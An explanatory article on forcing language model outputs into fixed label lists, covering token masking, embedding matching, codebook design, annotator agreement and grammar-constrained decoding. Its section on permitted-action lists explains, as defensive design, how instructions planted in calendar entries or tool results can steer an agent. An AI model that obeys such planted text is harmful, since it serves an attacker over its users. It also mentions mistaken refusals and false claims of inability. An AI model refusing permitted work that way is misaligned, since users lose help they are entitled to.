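# Constraining language model outputs to a closed set of permitted behaviours or categories

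## What it means to restrict a model to a fixed list

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it may word its answer to the same question differently each time it runs. Much of the software around such models cannot use free-form answers. A game engine, for example, needs the name of an action it can animate. Similarly, a researcher who counts refusals needs to put every reply in a category. In these cases, someone writes a list in advance, and every output must be an item from it. Such a list is called a closed set, and its items are called entries. Text that a model writes with no restriction on its wording is called its free output.

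One small closed set will serve as the running example. An assistant's response to a user must be exactly one of these:

- comply
- comply in part
- ask for clarification
- refuse as not permitted
- refuse as not able
- other

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate a contract and certify that the translation is accurate. The assistant translates the contract but says it cannot certify anything. A second model then reads the exchange and has to label it. The correct label is "comply in part", and the model must output exactly those words because the program that receives the label accepts only six strings.

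### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The software may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

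The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For an input x and an answer y of T tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

As an invented example, the model in the contract case might give the opening token "comply" a probability of 0.55, "refuse" 0.25, "The" 0.12 and "Partial" 0.05, with the remaining 0.03 spread over all other tokens. After "comply" it gives "in" 0.7, and after "comply in" it gives "part" followed by the end of the answer 0.98. The entry "comply in part" then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.38. No entry starts with "The" or "Partial", which have a combined probability of 0.17, so sampling will go off the list at the first token in at least one run out of six. Greedy decoding happens to pick the right entry here, but for another exchange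 "The" may be the most likely first token, and then greedy decoding will miss the list every time.

### Why an instruction is not enough

A prompt can list the permitted entries and tell the model to answer with one of them and nothing else. This shifts probability towards those entries, often nearly all of it, but other outputs remain possible.

Models differ greatly in how often they break a required format. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, stating the format only in the prompt and checking each reply with a validation program. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for gpt-5.6-sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate how often models would fail with a plain list, because the format also included length limits and a pattern for identifiers. Verma's classifier attributed only 8 of the 1,126 failures to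 a value outside a permitted list. The most common failure, with 681 cases, was an answer wrapped in code-block markers, which a program expecting the bare answer rejects. Removing the markers fixed just under half of these cases, because the rest also broke another rule.

Verma's software also sent each error back to the model and let it try again, and 948 of 973 runs eventually finished. A run had three steps and so needed at least three attempts, but Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.36 attempts per completed run.

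Small models make stranger errors. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) used open models of one to eight billion parameters to sort threats to 5G networks into the six security categories of the STRIDE scheme. They instructed the models to give the applicable category or categories without explanation. Some outputs named a network interface as if it were a category. Others explained the threat without naming a category, or named one that their own explanation contradicted. Some were blank, but no output included a statement that the model could not decide.

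The invalid outputs were concentrated in certain models and settings. The eight-billion-parameter models produced none when the researchers used the models' chat templates, the markup that separates the turns of a conversation. With its template and some worked examples in the prompt, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced invalid outputs in one of six cases under greedy decoding and in 70% of cases under sampling. The greedy rate is rough because it is based on only six outputs. For another one-billion-parameter model, the rate was lower under sampling, at 60% compared with 67% under greedy decoding.

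Other answers are near misses. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), which applied a fixed codebook with several models, reports labels such as "Formative Test" where the codebook had "Generate Formative Assessment". A reader can see what the label means, but a program that compares strings finds no match. In *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), where each answer consisted of a subject and a data model, 117 answers gave both names correctly but in swapped positions.

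A list may also be too long to write out in a prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) covers a task whose permitted names include 2.7 million entities from the Wikidata knowledge base, far more than a few examples can convey.

With a list of six short entries and a strong current model, an instruction and a forgiving parser will probably produce a permitted label in most cases. Whether that is enough depends on volume. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that labels 50,000 replies a day leaves 500 of them unlabelled.

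### Three places to step in

Before the model picks each token, software can block every token that cannot lead to an entry on the list. This technique, called masking, guarantees that the model's output is an entry. In the contract case, it blocks "The" and "Partial".

Another method, label scoring, compares the entries without having the model write an answer. The software takes each of the six strings in turn, has the model compute how probable it would be as the answer, and keeps the most probable one. Because the model generates no text, the result cannot contain stray wording.

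The remaining option is to let the model write freely and match its output to the list afterwards. If it writes "The assistant did half of what the user wanted", the software replaces that with the entry closest in meaning. Unlike masking and label scoring, this nearest-neighbour mapping keeps a free output that someone can later compare with the chosen entry, but it needs a way to measure closeness of meaning.

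### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual measure starts from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text. It comes from a separate model trained to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

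cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length drops out, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical. Say that the free output "I'm not allowed to help with that" has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5, and that three of the entries have the following made-up embeddings:

| Entry | Embedding | Sum of products | Lengths multiplied | Cosine |
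|---|---|---|---|---|
| comply | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.00 |
| refuse as not permitted | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| refuse as not able | (5, 12) | 15 + 48 = 63 | 5 × 13 = 65 | 0.97 |

The measure easily separates refusing from complying, but it selects the wrong refusal by a margin of 0.01. The coordinates were chosen to produce this error, but the risk is real because the two refusal entries share the same subject and most of their words. An embedding captures how related two texts are, and closely related texts can still differ in meaning.

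### Lists that govern and lists that describe

The six entries can be used in two ways. If the assistant must choose an entry before it replies, and a program then acts on that choice by, for example, releasing the answer or sending a stock refusal, the list controls what the system may do. The list can also be used to classify replies after they are sent, in which case it only describes what the model did. The same methods work for both uses, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

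*Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live multiplayer game in which a fixed list governs what characters can do. A language model drives the characters, but the game engine can run only 378 packaged behaviours, so the system uses cosine similarity to match the model's wording to one of them. When Guo and colleagues tested the matcher on intents they had written themselves, it matched "Take a photo with them" to an action in which the character photographs the other's naked body, with a cosine of 0.636. It correctly matched "Read a book quietly" to "Read a book" at 0.634, so the score could not be used to detect the error. Guo and colleagues point out that gestures of this kind only accompany a spoken behaviour, and that the game has a filter for content levels. Without such a filter, other people would see a mistake like this before anyone could correct it. With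 the six entries, the equivalent mistake would be refusing a harmless question or answering a dangerous one.

The closest precedent for using a list to describe responses is *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals that sorted 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It also labelled each non-compliant response by the reason given: lack of ability, the provider's policy, ethics, or no reason. In the running example, "comply", "comply in part" and the two refusal entries follow this scheme. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which sorts refusals into 16 categories, also distinguishes "not able" from "not permitted".

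A wrong label in such a study distorts the count but doesn't affect the user, who has already had the reply. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the responses and checked its labels against human ones. On the question of compliance, the two agreed in 95 out of 100 cases. Partial compliance made up only 4% of all responses, so an error rate of that size could make the figure for partial compliance very inaccurate if the errors fell there, even if the overall share of refusals stayed about right.

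A list made to describe a model's behaviour can come to govern it. Von Recum and colleagues want their labels to help developers audit training data and adjust how models refuse. Once a developer adds or removes examples based on those labels, labelling errors affect how the next model behaves.

### Validity, faithfulness and coverage

An output is valid if it is an entry on the list. A program can check this by comparing strings, and masking guarantees it. Faithfulness is harder to check, because it requires that the chosen entry mean the same as the free output or, where there was no free output, that it fit the case.

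An output can be valid without being faithful to the intent. When Guo and colleagues gave their matcher the intent "comfort a friend who seems sad", it returned "Express sadness/disappointment". That is one of the 378 permitted behaviours, so it passes any validity check and the engine will run it, but the character then acts out its own sadness instead of comforting the friend. The embeddings are presumably close because both texts are about sadness.

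An output can also be accurate and still be invalid. In Verma's study, a model gave an entity named after a street address the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter.

An answer can be on the permitted list and still be wrong. In a small experiment in *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had four small Qwen models judge film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". With masking, every answer was one of the two words, but between 5% and 18% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Removing the masking changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, because these models already kept to the list.

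Faithfulness also depends on how one interprets a response. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide what the user wanted, or do the reverse, and they classified each response by what it delivers. By that rule, the assistant with the contract complied in part. A reader who relies on the sentence "I cannot certify this" might well choose "refuse as not able" instead.

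A list has coverage if it contains a right entry for the case at hand. Without coverage, no method can be faithful. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer when the prompt and the model's prior reasoning are held fixed, but their proof assumes that the correct answer is on the list. In the game, no behaviour corresponds to "teleport to a different dimension". The nearest was "Jump", with a cosine similarity of 0.248, which was below the cut-off of 0.3, so the system used a safe default. The other impossible requests in the test scored above the cut-off, so the system would have run an unrelated action for each.

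The running example also has gaps, even with "other" at the end. A bare "No." is a refusal but gives no reason, so neither refusal entry fits. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, calling the request harmful or wrong. Such a reply mentions neither a rule nor a lack of ability. It could go under "refuse as not permitted" or "other", and the wording of the six entries doesn't make clear which.

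## Writing the list

The wording of the six-entry list leaves unclear where a bare "No." or a moral objection belongs. The fix depends on what the labels are for. Someone who only wants to know how often an assistant turns users away can merge the two refusal entries into one that covers every refusal. A developer who wants to reduce mistaken refusals needs a separate entry for each reason, because a false claim of inability needs a different correction from an overly strict reading of a rule.

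When a list governs what a system does, each entry should trigger a different action. If two kinds of refusal lead to the same stock message, combining them into one entry prevents the model from confusing them.

### How fine to make the entries

Finer entries carry more information, but models get them wrong more often. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) measured this on news reports, using four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each model labelled what one named party did to another, choosing from 15 kinds of action such as protest, threat or aid. These 15 entries fall into four groups (verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict), and the four groups fall into cooperation and conflict.

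The scores are F1 scores. For each entry, precision is the share of the model's uses of that entry that were correct, and recall is the share of cases belonging to that entry that the model correctly identified. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the entries' F1 scores, so a rare entry counts as much as a common one.

| Level | Entries | Macro-F1, names only | Macro-F1, detailed guidance |
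|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict | 2 | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| Verbal or material | 4 | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| Kind of action | 15 | 0.457 | 0.633 |

He and colleagues obtained the coarser labels by mapping the 15-way answers to broader categories, so many answers that were wrong at the finest level still correctly distinguished cooperation from conflict. The fine distinctions are hard because they don't follow keywords. In their scheme, a prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike is a threat, staging it is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is yielding, which counts as cooperation.

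For a list that only describes, it is usually safer to start with fine-grained entries, because an analyst can merge two entries later, but splitting one means rereading every reply. With a governing list, merging entries later doesn't undo what the program has already done based on the labels.

### Overlapping entries and multiple labels

Some lists contain entries that ordinary speakers would treat as synonyms. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has separate categories for a protest, a rally, a march and a demonstration. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave this list and its definitions to a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model reached an F1 of 0.78 on "protest" but 0.04 on "demonstration", a label it applied correctly only about one time in fifty. On a list of political violence in Pakistan, the same model scored 0.97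 on assassinations by drone. That list also has a similar entry for ordinary assassination, but the mention of a drone presumably tells them apart.

The usual remedy for overlap is an exclusion rule that assigns the borderline case to one category. The Pakistani scheme defines a riot as a clash between groups other than state forces, so students fighting the police count as a violent political demonstration. Such a rule works only if the prompt includes both entries. Halterman and Keith at first asked about one category at a time because an early model could not handle the whole list. They stopped because of the cost and because choosing the best category requires knowing the boundaries of the others.

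Models do not always follow the rule. One passage from a party manifesto called for more education funding, and Mistral labelled it "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the welfare entry explicitly excluded education.

That answer also gave two labels where the task allowed one. Halterman and Keith could keep their protest data single-label by leaving out stories with more than one type of event, but a live service has to label whatever arrives. Allowing any combination of the six entries would create 63 possible outputs, including contradictory ones such as "comply" with "refuse as not able".

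Two short lists often work better than a single list. Li and colleagues, for example, label compliance and the reason for refusing separately. If labellers also record the reason for partial compliance, they can label the contract reply "comply in part" from one list and "not able" from the other. With the single list of six, they have to leave out one of these facts.

### Names and definitions

A model that sees only the name of an entry has to rely on what the word usually means. Halterman and Keith call this the universal label assumption. Their example is Australia, where the Liberal Party is conservative, so an instruction to label statements as "liberal" could mean the ideology or the party. The meaning of "protest" also varies between datasets. The Pakistani dataset excludes non-violent protests, and other datasets disagree on whether an official's resignation can be a protest. In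 the document collection examined by *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which would be hard to guess from the name.

Social scientists deal with this by writing a codebook, a document that sets out what each category covers. Halterman and Keith propose a fixed format for each entry, which for one of the six might look like this:

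- **Name:** refuse as not able
- **Definition:** The assistant declines because it lacks an ability, a tool or information that the task requires.
- **Clarification:** Use this also when the assistant is mistaken about what it can do.
- **Exclusion:** If the assistant has the ability but cites a rule against using it, choose "refuse as not permitted".
- **Example:** "I have no access to your calendar."
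- **Counterexample:** "I'm not allowed to open private calendars."

The published version of the study, Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs*, describes seven tests of whether a model follows such text. One replaces the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and another shuffles the names so that each is paired with a different definition. A model that relied on the definitions would do as well as before, but Mistral 7B and Llama 8B both did worse on the Pakistani data under either change. A third test adds an arbitrary exclusion, such as that a category does not apply if the document discusses elephants, and checks that the model applies the exclusion when it is present and ignores elephants when it is absent. Both models did poorly on this test.

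Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook and measured Mistral's F1, weighted by how common each entry was. Mistral scored 0.53 with the full text, 0.29 with names alone, and 0.20 with names and their one-sentence definitions, so adding only the definitions to the names made the labels worse. But neither of the shorter prompts contained the closing reminder about how to answer, and removing that reminder alone from the full prompt lowered the score to 0.42. Some of the loss may therefore come from badly formed answers.

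He and colleagues found that definitions did help. Their models averaged 0.457 with names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when the prompt also had worked examples and rules for commonly confused pairs. They also repeated the renaming tests and again got low scores, but their prompts still mentioned some of the original names, so those scores do not show how much the names mattered.

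All of these models are small, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested GPT 5.4 and three other models on messages that players had written during economics experiments. One task was to recognise promises, and another was to rate how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed, on a game theory scale that few people outside the field know. Replacing one-line descriptions with the full codebook text, still without worked examples, raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on strategic reasoning from 47.4% to 81.3%. Accuracy on promises went from 73.2% to 74.2%, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

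For promises, the improvement came from worked examples. Adding the codebook's 21 examples to the full text raised accuracy to 88.2%. Asking GPT 5.4 to reason before answering did not make up for missing definitions, and on the strategic task it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the prompt had only the one-line description. Changing the layout hardly affected GPT 5.4 when the prompt included the full text.

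These accuracies cover only the messages on which two human annotators agreed, which leaves out the ones people found hardest. Even so, the pattern suggests that a term of art needs its definition written out. "Comply" and "refuse", in the running example, are everyday words like "promise", so borderline examples will probably help more than longer definitions.

The definitions can be short. *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025) uses label names of about five words and descriptions of about fifty. For datasets without descriptions, it has a model draft them from a few labelled examples. Someone who knows what the list is for should check these drafts, since the model may only restate the label's everyday meaning.

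### Long lists

Fifty-word descriptions fit easily into a prompt when the list has six entries, but for 142 entries they take up about 7,000 words before the text to be labelled. Halterman and Keith's longest list, a scheme of 142 categories for party manifestos, gave F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.21. In a sample of 62 answers from Mistral, 45% broke the instructions, for example by giving several labels or inventing one, compared with none for the list of 12 categories and 2% for the list of 8. The manifesto texts were also sentence fragments, so the length of the list was not the only difficulty.

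The order of the entries can also affect the model's predictions. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed prompt and changed nothing else, 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples changed. Anyone can run this check on a draft list because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

One response is to narrow the list for each case before the model makes its final choice. Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025), in *From Haystack to Needle*, do this in a loop, on datasets with 11 to 102 entries:

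1. The language model labels a batch of texts, choosing from the whole list.
2. A small conventional classifier learns from these labels, mistakes included, to estimate how probable each entry is for each text.
3. For each text, the software ranks the entries by that probability and drops the unlikely ones.
4. The language model chooses again from the shorter list, and the classifier learns from the new labels.

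After 15 rounds, each text gets the label it received most often. With an average of two candidates left per text, macro-F1 for Llama-3.1-70B rose by an average of 7.0 points over seven datasets. On a set of banking enquiries, it rose from 0.670 to 0.799. A majority vote over 15 ordinary attempts added only 1.6 points.

Most of the gain came from ranking the entries rather than shortening the list. When Vandemoortele and colleagues ranked the entries but kept all of them, the average gain was 5.5 points, or 78.6% of the total, even though they didn't tell the model that the order meant anything. This fits with the order effects He and colleagues found. The results come from single runs. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 3.3 points, so current models may gain even less.

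Narrowing the list can also remove the right entry. In this method, once the classifier drops a rare entry and the model stops choosing it, the entry cannot return. When shortlists averaged 1.5 candidates, errors on the difficult entries of one dataset built up from round to round. Vandemoortele and colleagues suspect that lists with many similar entries need longer shortlists, and suggest two to five candidates as a default. Embeddings can also be used to make the shortlist, but they too may leave out the right entry.

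A prompt can also keep every entry but shorten the explanations. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026), a large model writes definitions once, along with rules for pairs of entries that are easy to confuse. For each new text, the software retrieves the few relevant rules, and a cheaper model chooses an entry. This performed about as well as supplying every rule, with a much shorter prompt.

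A hierarchical list divides the choice into stages. The model might first decide whether the assistant complied, asked a question or refused, and then choose between kinds of refusal. Each stage has few options and needs only its own definitions, but a mistake at the first stage makes the right entry unavailable at the second. If each stage is right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of cases.

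He and colleagues compare their results with an older hierarchical system, ZSP Tree, which uses a decision tree to determine whether an action happened or was only promised. ZSP Tree scored 0.824 on the 15 entries, compared with 0.633 for the language models with the most detailed prompt. Its designers also wrote by hand the statements it tests against each text, so the comparison does not show how much of its higher score comes from the hierarchy.

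### Lists of permitted actions

When the entries are actions, the list works as a security boundary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the action-selector pattern, in which the model only translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives their results. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the model will read. Because the results never go back to the model, instructions hidden in them have no effect.

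One example is a customer service chatbot with three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the password settings, or point to the payment settings. If the program that runs the actions accepts nothing else, no prompt can make the chatbot delete an account. The model may still pick the wrong action, such as sending a customer who wants to change a password to the payment settings, but this is a nuisance that does no damage.

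The guarantee gets weaker when actions take arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant asked to send today's schedule to a manager. Before reading any outside data, the assistant fixes a two-step plan to read the calendar and email the manager. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change the email's contents. An argument with only a few legitimate values, such as the customer's own order numbers, can have its own closed set, but the body of an email cannot.

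A model may choose any entry by mistake or because an attacker steered it, so every entry has to be tolerable when it is the wrong choice. Checking this means imagining each action on the draft list carried out at the worst moment. "Issue a refund" might then become "prepare a refund for approval". However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An action that is harmless once may also be harmful when repeated a thousand times, so some entries need a limit on how often they can run.

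The game matched an innocent photo request to an entry that was acceptable only in some scenes. "Comply" is likewise not acceptable for every request, so if the six entries govern an assistant, it needs another check to prevent it from releasing a dangerous answer under that label.

### Testing a draft with two annotators

Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that language models make it tempting for researchers to skip defining their categories. A political scientist who has a model classify protests may never have to write a definition. Having two people label the same sample separately, using only the written entries in the draft list, makes that work necessary again.

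Suppose that two annotators label 100 replies, and that none of these needs "ask for clarification" or "other". The rows of this invented table show annotator A's labels and the columns annotator B's:

| A \ B | comply | comply in part | not permitted | not able | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 38 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| comply in part | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| not permitted | 0 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 24 |
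| not able | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 22 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on the diagonal, in 38 + 10 + 14 + 8 = 70 cases. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. A chose "comply" for 42% of the replies and B for 44%, so if they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have chosen it in 0.42 × 0.44, or about 18%, of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

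Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.70, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, added up over the entries:

p_e = 0.42 × 0.44 + 0.18 × 0.16 + 0.24 × 0.22 + 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 0.295

κ = (0.70 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

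Where the disagreements lie matters more than the single figure. Of the 30 disagreements in the table, 16 are between the two kinds of refusal. Merging those entries raises agreement to 86 cases and kappa to about 0.78. Merging is right if nobody needs the distinction, but a higher kappa alone does not justify it, because merging always removes some disagreement.

Otherwise someone has to read the 16 replies. If most say "I can't help with that", the definitions don't settle what "can't" means, and a new rule might reserve "not able" for replies that name a missing ability. If most call the request harmful without mentioning a rule or an ability, the list needs a third kind of refusal. The ten disagreements between "comply" and "comply in part" probably call for a rule about how much an assistant can leave out and still count as complying fully.

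Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one entry dominates. Suppose two annotators each label 95 of 100 replies "comply" and 5 "refuse", and they agree on 91 "comply" labels and 1 "refuse" label. They agree on 92% of the replies, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. The low value reflects a real problem with "refuse", since they agreed on just one of the nine replies that at least one of them labelled "refuse". To test a rare entry properly, the sample has to contain more examples of it than ordinary traffic would.

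For the two strategic-reasoning tasks in Çelebi and Penczynski's study, the experimenters paid annotators according to how well they agreed with each other, and told them where they had disagreed before a second round. Çelebi and Penczynski cite evidence that this makes annotators respond more closely to small changes in the instructions. But when the aim is to test the written list, a revised draft should go to people who haven't discussed the earlier one, along with replies they haven't seen. Otherwise they may agree because of a shared understanding that was never written down, which the model won't have.

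## Blocking tokens that lead off the list

Once the list is final, software can enforce it while the model writes. It first stores the entries in a prefix tree (also known as a trie), where entries with the same beginning share a path. The six labels for an assistant's response make a small tree. If every word is a single token, the tree allows these continuations:

| Text so far | Tokens that can come next |
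|---|---|
| (nothing) | comply, ask, refuse, other |
| comply | in, *end* |
| comply in | part |
| ask | for |
| ask for | clarification |
| refuse | as |
| refuse as | not |
| refuse as not | permitted, able |
| any other complete entry | *end* |

The word "comply" is both an entry and the start of another one, so after it the model can either stop or go on to "in". To produce an answer, the software repeats five steps:

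1. Run the model on the prompt and the text so far, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Find the current position in the tree and look up the tokens that can come next.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero. This is the masking.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalising.
5. Pick a token, add it to the text and move down the tree. Stop if it is the end token, and otherwise return to step 1.

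For a prompt x, the text so far y₁ … y_{t−1} and a candidate token v, the masked probability is

P_mask(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) = P(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / Z_t

if v can come next in the tree, and 0 if it cannot. Z_t is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the tokens that can come next.

In the contract case, the model gave "comply" 0.55 and "refuse" 0.25 as the first token. If "ask" and "other" have 0.02 between them, Z₁ is 0.82, and masking raises "comply" to 0.55 / 0.82, or 0.67. After "comply", the model gives "in" 0.70. If it gives the end token 0.25, masking raises "in" to 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74. Only one permitted entry begins with "comply in", so masking gives its remaining tokens a probability of 1. Masking therefore produces "comply in part" in 0.67 × 0.74, or about 49%, of runs, compared with 38% when the model writes freely.

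Tokenisers complicate the tree because they can split the same string in several ways. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which can be one token, two or three. If the tree stores only one split of an entry, the mask blocks the others, even though they spell the same permitted text.

### Grammars and JSON schemas

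A prefix tree can hold any finite list, but not an action such as "email the manager" followed by a message of any length, because the number of possible messages has no limit. A formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings, can describe such outputs. For example, one rule might define an output as the word "email", a name from the address book and some text. A program called an incremental parser replaces the tree lookup. It reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The other steps stay the same and work with both greedy decoding and sampling.

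The grammar can also change from one input to the next. To identify which person or place a name refers to, software can restrict the model to a few dozen candidates for that name instead of a catalogue of 470,000. As with other ways of narrowing a long list, the model can't choose the right entry if it is missing from the candidates.

Masking helps most when the model cannot learn the permitted names from the prompt. In the task with 2.7 million Wikidata names, a grammar raised the F1 score of LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model, from 17.5% to 36.0%.

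Most developers write a JSON schema instead of a grammar. JSON is a common text format for data with named fields, and a schema specifies which fields an output must have and what each may contain. A field can have its own closed set, so one schema could require a "label" field with one of the six entries and a "reason" field with any text. Masking software turns the schema into rules for which tokens can come next. *Jsonformer* (Willison, 2023) describes an early tool of this kind. When the schema allows only one token, such as a comma, the tool inserts it directly.

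*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names XGrammar, Outlines and Syncode as widely used masking tools. XGrammar works inside vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models, and Outlines works inside SGLang. For hosted models, the provider has to do the masking, because the customer usually cannot change the token probabilities. In a university lecture, Kasner (2025) lists JSON modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To enforce a list of labels, the provider has to support schemas with a fixed set of values, because a mode that guarantees only well-formed JSON still allows labels outside the list.

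The guarantee also depends on the software working properly. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents a competing tool, reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. Length limits can also break the guarantee. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, 11.6% of one small model's JSON answers to school mathematics problems were unreadable even with masking, presumably because the model reached the limit before closing the object. Comparing the final string with the list is therefore worthwhile even when masking is on.

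### How masking can favour the wrong entry

Renormalising can favour an entry that has a lower overall probability under the model. Suppose a user wants a certified translation and an assistant must choose between "ask for clarification" and "refuse". For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "ask", 0.20 to "refuse" and 0.50 to tokens that start neither entry. After "refuse", it always ends its answer. After "ask", it assigns only 0.10 to "for clarification", because most of the probability goes to "a certified translator".

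Masking removes the 0.50 probability on the blocked tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.50, so "ask" gets 0.60 and "refuse" gets 0.40. After "ask", the tree allows only "for clarification", so masking raises the probability of those words from 0.10 to 1. The assistant therefore asks for clarification in 60% of runs.

The model's own probabilities for the whole entries are very different:

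| | ask for clarification | refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rest of the entry | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Whole entry | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Share under masking | 60% | 40% |
| Share among free answers that are on the list | 13% | 87% |

The last row shows the result if the model wrote freely and the software kept only the answers on the list. "Ask for clarification" would make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20), or 13%, of the answers kept. Masked greedy decoding makes the error worse. It outputs "Ask for clarification" every time because "Ask" is the most probable permitted first token.

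The error arises because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to an entry, not how likely the model is to complete that entry. The low probability of "for clarification" becomes visible only after the software has committed to "ask". The output is valid but not faithful, because telling a user to ask a certified translator is a way of refusing.

### Grammar-aligned decoding and later corrections

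Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that this distortion affects masking in general. They argue that a restricted model should produce each permitted output in proportion to the probability the model itself gives it:

Q(y) = P(y) / (sum of P(y′) over all permitted outputs y′)

In the example, Q is 13% for "ask for clarification" and 87% for "refuse". To sample from Q one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by what may follow it:

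Q(v | text so far) ∝ P(v | text so far) × c(text so far + v)

Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. It is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a permitted output. The value of c is 0.10 for "ask" and 1 for "refuse", so the weights are 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, which give the right shares. Ordinary masking treats every c above zero as 1.

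They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time when it writes freely. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the model could only finish with 00000, which breaks the instruction.

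ASAp, the correction that Park and colleagues propose, estimates c from repeated samples. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. In the two-entry example, the mask removes 0.90 of the probability after "ask". After the first run that goes through "ask", ASAp reduces that word's weight from 1 to 0.10, and later runs have the correct shares.

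This can take a very long time on larger grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. More faithful sampling didn't always give more correct answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. Park and colleagues explain that masking happened to favour the most likely output on the second problem.

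Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance, which makes the correction much faster. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 free outputs and train a small model to predict, from the parser's current state and the candidate token, whether the output will end up valid. The software multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the best versions came about four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking. The fastest version that used the parser's state took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. These tests measured how well the outputs matched the model's own probabilities, not whether they were correct.

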